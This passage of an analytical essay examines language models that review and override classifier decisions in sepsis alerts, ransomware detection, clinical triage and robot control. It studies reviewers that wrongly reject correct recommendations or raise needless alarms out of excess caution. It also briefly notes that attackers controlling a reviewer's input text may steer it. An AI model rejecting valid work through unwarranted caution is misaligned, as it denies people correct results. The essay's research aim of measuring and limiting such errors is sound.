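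Newer models can avoid this weakness. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the second version of the Epic model performed only slightly worse when it had to predict sepsis before clinicians recognised it. The area under the ROC curve was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the median warning time was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they used only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only those made before the first lactate test. It is even more important to test a system that reads doctors' opinions on predictions made before those doctors recognise sepsis.

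A designer could also ask for information that doesn't depend on anyone suspecting sepsis. Prasad and colleagues started with a model that used age, sex and vital signs at arrival, then added the answers to three yes-or-no questions and whether the patient had a major existing illness. Across four hospitals, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.74–0.79 to 0.78–0.83. A language model could look for such facts in the first nursing note, before a doctor has formed an opinion.

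### The developers' replies

Shashikumar and colleagues argue that many of the false alarms were useful. Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that in 31 (62%), bacterial infection was suspected when the alarm sounded. The developers' blog post, *COMPOSER-LLM*, counts such cases as true alarms and reports an "effective" positive predictive value above 80%.

An alarm for a serious infection that hasn't become sepsis could help a patient, but the review doesn't show whether staff learned anything new from the alarm. Within the band, the alarm sounds only if Mixtral finds a suspected infection, so the doctors were partly confirming the system's own criterion. Both doctors were authors of the study, and they did not compare these alarms with COMPOSER's false alarms, many of which may also have involved infections.

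The developers also report that the patient's actual diagnosis was among the system's top five for 83.1% of false alarms in the first period and 73.2% in the silent test. The ranked list could therefore help a doctor even when the sepsis alarm is false.

### After the system went live

The hospitals began using COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the first eight months of COMPOSER-LLM with the previous 20 months of COMPOSER alone. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts, down from 25–30%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this change was not statistically significant.

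The lower share is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the alarms became more useful. The new system selects patients whose notes suggest an infection, so clinicians should be less likely to answer that they don't suspect one.

COMPOSER alone produced 2,539 alerts, about 127 a month, while COMPOSER-LLM produced 1,978, about 247 a month. This increase is harder to reconcile with the silent test, in which the full system appeared to raise fewer than half as many alarms as COMPOSER alone. Based on the reported percentages, "no infection suspected" answers rose from roughly 32–38 a month to 44–54. The abstract doesn't explain the increase. The departments may have been busier or have counted alerts differently, but false alarms that the researchers' rule had ignored would also raise the count.

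It is unknown whether the language model's review saves lives, and no randomised trial of the COMPOSER-LLM alarm seems to have appeared. The before-and-after study *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* associated COMPOSER with a 17% relative fall in in-hospital sepsis deaths, but it tested the classifier without Mixtral. A later randomised trial at the same hospitals, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026), tested a different tool, in which Llama 3.1 8B checked sepsis care after patients had left and doctors received feedback. Doctors' compliance with a sepsis care standard rose by 13 percentage points, but deaths did not differ significantly.

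## When the language model overrules correct decisions

Unlike the sepsis reviewer, which mainly cancelled false alarms, the reviewer in the ransomware study by Iqbal and colleagues (revised November 2026) mainly added alarms, and about half of those were false. It found 330 files of ransomware (malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) that the detector had missed, but it also turned 320 correct "benign" verdicts into false alarms.

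The detector examines each file in up to three stages. The first, static analysis, reads the file without running it, and a score below 0.20 or above 0.70 is usually enough to classify the file. Otherwise, dynamic analysis runs the file on an isolated machine and observes its behaviour. If the result is still unclear, the detector examines the machine's memory. It combines the scores from the stages that ran in a weighted average with fixed weights.

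When the evidence conflicts, the system calls a reviewer that uses Phi-3 Mini and Qwen2.5-3B, two small language models from 2024. The reviewer discusses the detector's findings in the roles of manager, advocate and sceptic, without seeing the file itself. It can then confirm the verdict or raise or lower it by one tier. The system called the reviewer on about 3,870 of the 12,439 test files (31.1%).

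The test set had 6,230 ransomware files and 6,209 harmless ones. These error counts follow from the published rates.

| System | Missed ransomware | False alarms | All errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 728 | 4 | 732 | 0.9376 |
| Detector with reviewer | 398 | 324 | 722 | 0.9417 |
| Static and dynamic analysis of every file, no reviewer | 435 | 4 | 439 | 0.9635 |

The review removed ten errors overall, which could easily be chance, and raised F1 by 0.0041. It also raised the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds. The figures of 330 and 320 appear to be differences between the totals of two runs, so they may leave out overrides that cancelled each other out.

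Running both static and dynamic analysis on every file without a language model produced 283 fewer errors than the system with language model review. It also scored lower on the researchers' cost scale, at 10 units per file compared with 14.07.

Many of the errors the reviewer was meant to catch probably came from the memory stage. The memory model labelled almost nothing as ransomware, so its low scores pulled down the average for files that were already in doubt. Of the 773 files that reached this stage, 432 were ransomware that the detector had missed. Flagging all 773 would have corrected those 432 errors and introduced at most 339, leaving no more than 639 errors across the test. That rule is based on the test results and would need checking on other files, but it shows that the baseline for the reviewer was low.

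Two other figures in the paper look wrong. It reports that review lowered the F1 for naming the ransomware family from 0.9748 to 0.9417, but the system names the family before the review and doesn't change it afterwards. The lower figure is also the F1 for detecting ransomware, so someone probably copied it into the wrong table. The paper also describes a collection of 16,028 files with 20% kept for testing, which would be about 3,200 files, but it reports 12,439 test files. Another table lists 22,258 ransomware files, so the collection was probably larger than described. If it wasn't, most of the test files were also training files, and the detector's accuracy is overstated.

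### When ransomware is rare

Half of the test files were ransomware, a far higher share than most organisations would see. The table shows how the positive predictive value changes if ransomware becomes rarer but the system keeps the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

| Share of files that are ransomware | Positive predictive value, detector alone | Positive predictive value, with reviewer | Added false alarms per additional ransomware file found |
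|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 1 |
| 10% | 99.3% | 66.6% | 9 |
| 1% | 93% | 15% | 96 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 2% | 970 |

Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, of which 1,000 are ransomware. The detector alone finds 883 of them and raises 64 false alarms. With a language model reviewing the detector's decisions, the system finds 936 and raises about 5,170 false alarms. An analyst used to trusting nearly every alarm would now find that about five in six were false.

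The detector's 93% is uncertain because it is based on only four false alarms in the test. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%, which is still far above 15%.

The reviewer's contradictions carried some information. The reviewer raised the verdict on 45% of the ransomware that the detector had missed and on 5.2% of the harmless files that it had correctly passed, so the trigger and reviewer together had a likelihood ratio of about 8.8. In the test, the odds that a "benign" verdict was right were 8.5 to 1 before a contradiction and close to even after it. When only 1% of files are ransomware, those odds start at about 850 to 1 and are still 96 to 1 after a contradiction. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) draws a similar lesson from simulations of medical labelling and recommends prompts that prioritize specificity when a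 finding is rare.

At 1% prevalence, the review reduces harm only if missing a ransomware file is more than 96 times as bad as a false alarm. It may well be, since one infection can shut down a company. That would justify trying to catch more ransomware, but the detector's own score offered a better way to do so than the review.

### What a lower threshold could have done

The detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.9989. That value alone is enough to calculate a minimum sensitivity for the detector's score at the reviewed system's false positive rate.

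Let A be the area, f a false positive rate and t the sensitivity at that rate. An ROC curve never falls as the false positive rate rises. To the left of f, its height is therefore at most t, and to the right it is at most 1. The area can't be larger than the two rectangles with those heights:

A ≤ f × t + (1 − f) × 1

Rearranging gives

t ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/f

The reviewed system caught 93.6% of ransomware, with a false positive rate of 5.2% (324/6,209). Since the area under the score's ROC curve (A) is 0.9989, the score alone must catch at least 97.9% of ransomware at that false positive rate, or about 97.8% after allowing for rounding in the published area. Using the score alone with a lower threshold would have missed at most about 137 ransomware files instead of 398, with the same number of false alarms.

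The same inequality implies that the score alone could have matched the reviewer's sensitivity of 93.6% with a false positive rate of at most 1.8%, or about 112 false alarms instead of 324. If 1% of files were ransomware, the positive predictive value would be at least 34%, more than twice the reviewed system's.

This bound holds only if the published area describes the final combined score on the same files. That seems likely, because the reviewer changes verdicts but not scores, and the paper gives the same area with and without it. A designer would also have to choose the threshold on other files and might not find the best one. Even if the area describes something else, the simpler system in the first table beat the reviewer.

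The best remaining argument for a reviewer is that it might help detect new ransomware. When Iqbal and colleagues held out one family at a time from training, the detector caught only 28% to 64% of that family's files, and there is no reason to expect its ROC curve to be as good on unfamiliar families. A language model might recognise a method of attack that was missing from the detector's training data. But the researchers didn't call the reviewer in this test, so nobody knows if it would have helped.

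### More cautious or more accurate?

Iqbal and colleagues conclude that their reviewer was biased towards raising verdicts. The direction of its overrides is weak evidence for this. The detector had missed 728 ransomware files and produced only four false alarms, so even a perfect reviewer would have raised almost every verdict it changed. This reviewer raised roughly 650 verdicts, which is close to the right number, but half of them were for the wrong files.

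At 1% prevalence, the same behaviour would be far too cautious. The reviewer would raise about 5,150 verdicts in every 100,000 files, when only 117 needed raising. A language model that judges one file at a time can't distinguish these situations unless the prompt gives the prevalence.

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss fewer cases. It may be better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, or it may need less evidence to raise an alarm. A study of patients with bleeding from a burst brain artery gives a clear example of the second reason. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists to predict which of 216 patients would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the brain.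 Each made predictions from the data available on days 1, 3 and 5.

GPT-5.5 wrongly rated 3.3% to 11.7% of the patients who developed the complication as low risk, depending on the day. The rates were 11.7% to 15.0% for one specialist and 16.7% to 23.3% for the other. But GPT-5.5 was no better at ranking patients by risk. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the specialists. It missed fewer cases because only 21.8% of its ratings were low risk, compared with about 40% of the specialists'. Among patients who never developed the complication, it gave a low-risk rating only 30.5% of the time, compared with about 53% for the specialists.

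A hospital that let GPT-5.5 raise the specialists' ratings would probably catch more complications but order many more unnecessary scans. The specialists could get much the same result by being more cautious themselves. GPT-5.5 was not significantly better at any point than SEBES, a simple score for brain swelling on the first scan, which had an area under the ROC curve of 0.72. The hospital also could not rely on GPT-5.5's stated confidence to identify useful overrides, since about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

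Some language models lean towards alarm, while others lean the other way. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with doctors' decisions on 39,375 emergency patients. The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did, but they differed on hospital admission. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3.1 made three to five times as many unnecessary admissions as missed ones, while GPT-5 Thinking more often sent home patients whom doctors had admitted. The study treated the doctors' decisions as correct, so some of these disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes.

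Newer models can also lean toward too little or too much urgency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of 150 answers per model to questions about breathing problems, Grok 4.1 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough 20 times and too urgent 11 times. For ChatGPT-5.5, the counts were 7 and 8. Switching the reviewing model could therefore change which kind of error it introduces more often.

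### How a correct decision comes to look wrong

A reviewer can overrule a correct decision because it expects more proof than the case can provide. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, using real reviews as evidence. Some recommendations were right, and the others broke exactly one requirement. The researchers varied only how they labelled the evidence and how much detail they gave about earlier checks of the recommendation.

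The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whichever account they saw. But a detailed account made some models reject more correct recommendations. The table shows the results when reviews weren't labeled by restaurant.

| Model | Right recommendations rejected, no account | Right recommendations rejected, most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
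| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |

The models' ability to separate right from wrong recommendations didn't fall, but their threshold for accepting one rose. The rise was statistically clear only for the first three models. About 60% of the false rejections included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this objection and cut Qwen's false-rejection rate under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the model treated a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed it.

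Harmless files seldom come with proof that they are harmless, so a ransomware reviewer with this habit would raise many false alarms. Iqbal and colleagues don't analyse their reviewer's reasons, so it is unclear whether this is what happened. In the restaurant test, Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so it would not have helped identify the wrong rejections.

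A striking detail can also influence a language model more than the detail that should determine its answer. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two small models on 355 pairs of construction scenes. Each pair had the same worker and excavator, close together in one image and far apart in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled 74% of the safe, far-apart scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B labeled all of them hazardous.

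The models had not failed to see the distance. Zhou could recover it from their internal activations, and both usually gave the closer scene a higher hazard score. Zhou describes the score as

S = b + Δ × r + ε

where r is 1 if the worker is close and 0 if not, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, ε is random variation and b is the average score of a far-apart scene. A score above zero means "hazard". If b is well above zero, most safe scenes trigger an alarm, however accurately the model registers distance. The presence of a worker affected the score 2.4 times as much as distance did in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker from the images, Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11%.

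Making the decision depend on Qwen's internal estimate of distance raised specificity from 36% to 58% at the same sensitivity, and worked better than moving the threshold. A designer who can't access a model's activations could ask the model only whether the worker is within the machine's reach, and let a fixed rule decide. Zhou's result suggests this could help but isn't a direct test of it.

Prevalence is especially easy for a reviewer to neglect because the individual case doesn't reveal it. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 ignored base rates about as often as people do, and earlier research in which language models did better with probabilities written as counts. "Ten of every 1,000 files we scan are ransomware" may therefore work better in a prompt than "the prior probability is 1%". Applying the prevalence in the combining rule is safer still, because the designer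 can check the arithmetic there.

Language models are also good at explaining either verdict. A program that encrypts thousands of files, deletes old copies and contacts a remote server could be ransomware or backup software, and a model can write a convincing paragraph for each. Having one copy of the model act as advocate and another as sceptic produces both paragraphs but adds no evidence to decide between them. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) describes a false alarm in which a model checking a mathematical solution wrote that a calculation was correct but flagged the step anyway. Most of the false alarms were reportedly like this.

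The same study found that context can make a reviewer more lenient. After seeing an earlier audit and repair, models flagged less in all 15 combinations of model and wording. In three of these, the change was an improvement, because false alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points and detection by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. An apparently minor addition to the prompt can therefore move the reviewer's threshold.

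Some of the errors a reviewer introduces come from gaps in its knowledge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), language models checked a different model's work and raised 1,995 false positives. At least 136 of these claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, apparently because it wasn't in the reviewer's training data. The number is approximate because the researchers sorted the errors by keyword and didn't verify the categories. An old model reviewing new software could easily make this mistake, and its severity ratings wouldn't reveal it, since reviewers rated 54.7% of their false positives major or critical.

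### Broken legs

People were overruling statistical scores long before language models existed. The classic argument for letting them comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, even though he was a leading advocate of statistical prediction. In 1954, he imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg would overrule the equation.

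The broken leg is a good reason for an override because the equation doesn't include it, anyone can check it, and it almost settles whether the person will go to the cinema. If a broken leg is 1,000 times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go out, the odds of a cinema trip fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 110. But people may treat much weaker facts as equally good reasons for an override.

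Hiring gives some evidence that human reviewers overrule correct recommendations. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendations, and they had information it didn't capture because they had met the applicants. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 131 locations, introducing the test increased the time that new workers stayed by about 15%. Some individual exceptions may have been wise, but managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires, on average, than managers who had similar applicants and overruled it less.

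Overrides of reoffending scores have a similar record, and they lean strongly towards caution. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that professionals using a risk score in Ontario changed the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and that 94.1% of those changes were increases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals. Parent et al. (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, cite studies that found the same with a score for young offenders. Cohen et al., in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, place these results in more than 60 years of research in which unstructured professional judgement predicted less well than statistical tools, though most of that research compared judgement with the tools rather than testing overrides.

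The lean toward higher ratings is easy to understand, because a person rated low risk who commits a crime may end up in the news, while nobody can identify the person rated high risk who would have been harmless. Part of the overrides' poor record could also be misleading. If a higher rating leads to closer supervision that prevents a crime, a correct override will look like a mistake.

### How far the comparison goes

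A reviewer needs new information and also needs to give it the right weight. The managers in the hiring study had plenty of new information, but their exceptions still seem to have done harm on average. The ransomware reviewer had no new information, because it saw only what the detector had already found.

The comparison with hiring managers is less useful for predicting how often a language model will be wrong. A designer can run the model on thousands of past cases, count the errors it corrects and the errors it introduces, and stop it from overriding the classifier wherever it introduces more than it corrects. Nobody can test a hiring manager this way, because the manager would remember the applicants when judging them again under different rules.

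Language models may also be more consistent than people, whose judgements of the same case can vary from day to day. When Ay and colleagues repeated 60 of their assessments twice, GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same risk categories each time (kappa 0.89). But if 15 firms use the same model, it may wrongly reject the same harmless program at all of them on the same day, whereas their managers would make different mistakes.

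A manager might override a classifier to favour a friend, and a parole officer might do so for fear of blame. A language model doesn't have these motives, but someone who controls the text it reads may be able to steer it. Iqbal and colleagues did not test such attacks.

Meehl's example suggests that the reviewer should need more than disagreement to override the classifier. It would have to name a specific fact that the classifier didn't use and that code or a person can confirm. A detached oxygen sensor on the hospital ward would qualify. So might a ransom demand in the text of a file that the detector has passed, if the detector doesn't already look for one.

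The designer would still have to measure how strong each fact is. When 1% of files are ransomware, a fact needs a likelihood ratio above about 850 to overturn a "benign" verdict if a missed file and a false alarm are equally bad, or above 8.5 if a missed file is 100 times as bad. A ransom demand could plausibly exceed the higher threshold, but a general impression that the file looks suspicious might not exceed even the lower one.

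## Deadlines, missing answers and safe defaults

Even a correct override is useless if it arrives after the system has had to act, so designers need to budget time for sensing, scoring, review and action. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its classifier is unsure whether something 70 metres ahead is an obstacle. A language model takes two seconds to review the image. The other figures are invented but plausible.

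| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Scoring | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Review | 2.0 s | 40 m |
| Brakes take hold | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 4.0 s | 40 m |
| Total | 6.5 s | 90 m |

Without the review, the car stops after 50 metres. If it waits for the review at full speed, it hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The time available for review is

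review time = (d − v²/2a)/v − t

where d is the distance to the hazard, v the speed, a the braking deceleration and t the sum of the other delays. Here it is (70 − 40)/20 − 0.5, or one second.

Instead of relying on a faster reviewer, the car could brake gently, at 3 m/s², as soon as the score falls in the uncertainty band, then brake fully if the review confirms the obstacle. It would stop after about 62 metres. If the obstacle turned out to be a shadow, the car would have lost only about a quarter of its speed.

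### Why average delays mislead

In the ransomware study by Iqbal and colleagues, adding the reviewer raised the 95th percentile of decision time from 218 milliseconds to 22.75 seconds. The mean of 6.6 seconds is misleading because few files can have taken close to that long. A review added about 21 seconds on average, while files that skipped it still took a fraction of a second. The 95th percentile covers all files, so it understates the delay for reviewed ones. The slowest 5% of all files make up 16% of the reviewed files, so about one review in six took longer than 22.75 seconds. Such a delay may be acceptable if the system holds the file until the verdict arrives, but not if the file is already running.

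A model's slowest responses can also change which model is the better choice. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long language models took to handle spoken-style commands to a humanoid robot, including any tool calls. GPT-4o-mini had a median of 4.4 seconds and a 95th percentile of 13.0, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a median of 5.9 and a 95th percentile of 8.5. With a nine-second deadline, Gemini would be late less often, despite its higher median. Qwen3 8B, running locally, had a median of 1.26 seconds and a 95th percentile of 1.66. Longer prompts can slow a model down. In an early run without caching, a Claude model's median rose from 17.6 to 85.0 seconds as the session grew longer.

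### How robots wait for an answer

According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), designers rarely specify what a robot does while its language model is reasoning. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues proposed an influential solution in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). Their drone has several fallbacks, such as landing in a field or hovering in a holding area.

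1. In normal flight, the controller recalculates its route about ten times a second and keeps at least one fallback within reach.
2. A fast detector, which compares the scene with familiar ones, flags something unusual and calls the language model.
3. While the model reasons, the controller follows a path that keeps every prepared fallback within reach.
4. The model either chooses a fallback or dismisses the anomaly, and the drone acts on the answer.

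The third step works because the plans for all the fallbacks must begin with the same commands:

uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for every step k up to K

Here uᵢ(k) is the command at step k of the plan for fallback i, and K is the longest delay the designers expect. The drone usually slows and descends while it waits.

In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model chose. Another controller, which kept fallbacks within reach in normal flight but ignored the model's delay, succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after the event succeeded in 15%. A mathematical proof guarantees the perfect score, but only if the model answers within a time limit, K, which the simulation set at 1.5 seconds. When the researchers timed real calls from the drone's computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 with step-by-step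 reasoning took 18.9. They left what to do after a timeout to future work. The proof doesn't cover whether the model chooses well. In a separate text-only test, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

Doing the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong can shorten the wait. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), models picked out possible landing places and listed likely dangers while a drone flew normally, which took about 4 to 16 seconds per query. The drone stored the results, so in an emergency it needed 0.011 seconds to check a location against the listed dangers and 1.28 seconds to plan a route.

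The stored lists also seemed to improve accuracy. On data from a walking robot, the best version reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the best reasoning model queried live. That version used Qwen2 embeddings. Versions with two other embedding models scored only 0.73 and 0.66, but Qwen2 was the worst of the three on simulated boat scenes. A designer who doesn't test the embedding model on the relevant kind of scene could easily lose the advantage.

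Ships give a model more time to answer. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, had a model choose between holding position and a few short manoeuvres that software had already checked for open water. A human operator could take over with a joystick at any time. They cite a study in which takeovers on inland vessels could take more than 20 seconds, so a model that answers within 10 seconds can still be useful. In 40 harbour scenes, models that answered within 10 seconds recognised most of what slower models did.

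Sinha and colleagues' method needs a known limit on the model's delay, but the method in Hassan Iqbal's *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026) does not. His simulated delivery robot calculates the latest moment it can start braking and still avoid walls and the predicted paths of pedestrians. A clock applies the brakes at that moment whether or not the model has answered. If an answer arrives, the robot adopts the new route only after it passes the same check.

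The reviewer was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that read signs marking a corridor as closed. The robot entered a closed corridor in about 25% of missions when the model answered immediately and in 1% when it reasoned fully, but full reasoning could take most of a minute on the robot's computer. In one setting, the robot had 64% fewer late arrivals when it moved until the deadline instead of stopping at once.

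In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anyone while moving, but in 23% of the main set, pedestrians walked into it after it had stopped. Real people would probably collide with it less often, because the simulated pedestrians never gave way. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat stopping as safe everywhere, since a car that stops on a motorway can also be hit.

Repeating the last command is often a worse default. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested driving models in simulation and repeated the previous command whenever a new plan was late. With a deadline of half a second, the model SimLingo collided on 80% to 90% of routes. Collisions stayed near their normal rate when the camera image froze for up to three seconds but the model kept planning with the car's current speed and position. A safe default should therefore respond to the machine's current state even if the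 reviewer's view of the scene is out of date.

### When no usable answer arrives

A review can fail because the answer arrives late or the service is down. The model may also refuse the request, return something the program can't read, or judge a case from text that is cut off or otherwise incomplete. In each case the system can keep the classifier's decision, take a protective action or call a person.

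The worst choice is to let the default for missing answers be an accident of how the code was written. Under the sepsis rules, an alarm in the uncertainty band needs a "yes" from the language model, so a program that treated a missing answer as "no" would cancel the alarm. In the invented hospital, the model reviews 1,200 patients, 360 of whom have sepsis. If 5% of its answers went missing at random, this program would cancel the alarms for 18 patients with sepsis, whereas the working reviewer would have cancelled about 3 of them.

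Whether to keep the classifier's decision or take the protective action depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, the same comparison used earlier to set the threshold. With a missed case ten times as bad, the break-even risk was 9%. The risk in this band is 30%, so the default for the whole band should be to raise the alarm. The table gives suggested defaults for a patient whose score of 0.62 would have raised an alarm under the old threshold, and for a file that the malware detector has narrowly passed.

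| Failure | First response | Sepsis score of 0.62 | Narrowly passed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Ignore the answer if it arrives later | Keep the classifier's alarm | Protect: hold the file |
| Outage | Stop calling until a test call works | Keep the classifier's alarm | Keep the classifier's decision, and review the file later |
| Malformed output | Retry once if time allows | Keep the classifier's alarm | Protect: hold the file |
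| Refusal | Log it, and don't resend the same prompt | Call a person | Call a person |
| Truncated input | Discard the verdict and send the text in parts | Call a person if that fails | Protect: hold the file |
| Incomplete notes or analysis | Check for missing items before the call | Keep the classifier's alarm until the notes arrive | Protect: hold the file until the analysis finishes |

For the moving car, the default in every row is to slow down and stop somewhere safe, because no person can answer in one second.

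The file's default changes in an outage because holding 31% of all files for several hours could shut down the company. A firm that fears ransomware more than lost work might still hold the files. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents, sets the default according to risk. If the safety check times out, the system blocks a high-risk action and requests an urgent audit, but it may let a lower-risk action proceed if it logs and escalates the case.

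The program should handle refusals separately because they are unlikely to be random. A model may refuse to discuss text that looks like an attack, so the refused files could include some of the most dangerous. Truncated input is harder to notice because the model can return a confident, well-formed verdict on only part of a document. The program should count the words it sends and compare the count with the model's limit.

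Only some failures are worth retrying. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a software company's recipe for content moderation, retries after a rate limit or server error but not after a rejected password or a request for a model that the provider has retired. Retries must also fit the time budget, since three attempts of two seconds each would take six seconds. The recipe also has Claude fill in a fixed form, so the program rarely has to interpret free text, although a verdict in the correct format can still be wrong.

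A second copy of the same model is a poor backup. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering, reports that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use a different design. The backup for a language-model reviewer could therefore be a simple rule.

### When many cases become uncertain at once

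A reviewer that keeps up on an ordinary day can fall far behind when conditions change. Suppose a company scans 300 files an hour and sends 31% to a reviewer that handles one at a time and takes 21 seconds for each. That is 93 reviews an hour, and the reviewer can manage 171. If files arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = ρs/(2(1 − ρ))

where s is the time per review and ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. With ρ at 0.54, the wait is about 12 seconds. At 0.9, it is about 95 seconds, although the reviewer still has spare capacity.

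Now suppose the company installs new software and the detector's results become uncertain for 80% of files. The reviewer receives 240 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by about 69 an hour. After two hours, a newly arrived file waits roughly 48 minutes. Even if the share of uncertain files then returns to normal, the backlog takes another hour and three-quarters to clear.

The delay comes when the classifier is receiving unfamiliar cases and probably making more errors. The reviewer may also slow down if it shares a computer with other tasks. In live tests of the delivery robot, Qwen3-4B's reasoning about signs took 26 seconds when its computer was otherwise idle and 45 seconds when the computer was also processing camera images.

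If the reviewer takes the oldest cases first and the wait exceeds the deadline, every answer will be late. The program should drop cases that it can't finish in time, apply the default to them, and use its remaining capacity on the cases where a review prevents the most harm. It should also alert the operator when the number of calls rises suddenly, because this may be the first sign that the classifier's data have changed. *The Alignment Flywheel* recommends a circuit breaker, which stops the calls after repeated timeouts and puts the whole system into a restricted mode.

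### Fixed limits around the reviewer

The Simplex architecture hands control from a complex component to a simple, verified one when danger approaches. It was originally a way to try out new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Engineers also call this pattern run-time assurance and have applied it to aircraft and spacecraft.

Although a language-model reviewer reverses the Simplex order, a designer can combine the two by letting the reviewer propose an action and giving a fixed check the power to reject it. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. They distinguish shielding, which blocks or changes a single action, from switching, which hands control to the safe controller. In the car, the combined system could work like this:

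1. The classifier reports a stop sign with a middling score.
2. The car starts to slow down, and the language model reviews the image.
3. The model answers that the sign is a picture on a billboard and recommends driving on.
4. A fixed check confirms that the road ahead is clear and the car can still stop within the distance it can see. If not, the check rejects the advice.
5. If no acceptable answer arrives by the deadline, the safe controller stops the car.

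The reviewer can prevent a needless stop but can't switch off the emergency brake. The limits can cover more than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a command would take a vehicle into a restricted area or leave it unable to finish its journey within its remaining budget. When a check rejects advice, the log should show which limit the advice broke. *ADMITBench* (2026) records this in its tests of language models that advise industrial operators.

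Fixed limits cover only what engineers can measure and write down, which is a serious weakness. A check can prove that a drone will reach a roof without hitting anything, but it may have no measurement for whether the roof is on fire, which is why the drone needed a language model. If the model wrongly dismisses the fire, the check may let the drone land. Fixed limits therefore protect best against errors that break a physical limit and least against mistakes about what a scene means.

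### The guidance for industrial systems

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, for example in dams, power stations and water treatment plants. On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

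The sentence is strong advice rather than a ban, since the guidance is voluntary and the sentence appears in a table of risks. In the main text, the agencies are less strict and ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. They define safety as physical safety, so the warning doesn't cover a reviewer that checks files on an office network. They give the warning because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They cite no error rates, and the best models have improved since.

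The guidance also raises concerns that would remain even with better models. The agencies warn that AI may not meet strict timing requirements, and they ask for a way to return each AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend setting thresholds in advance for when to switch back.

A language model that could cancel a gas alarm would clearly be making a safety decision, while one that only explained the alarm to an operator would not. A false explanation could still mislead the operator. A model that could add alarms but not cancel them is harder to classify because, according to the guidance, false alarms can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns or even safety incidents.

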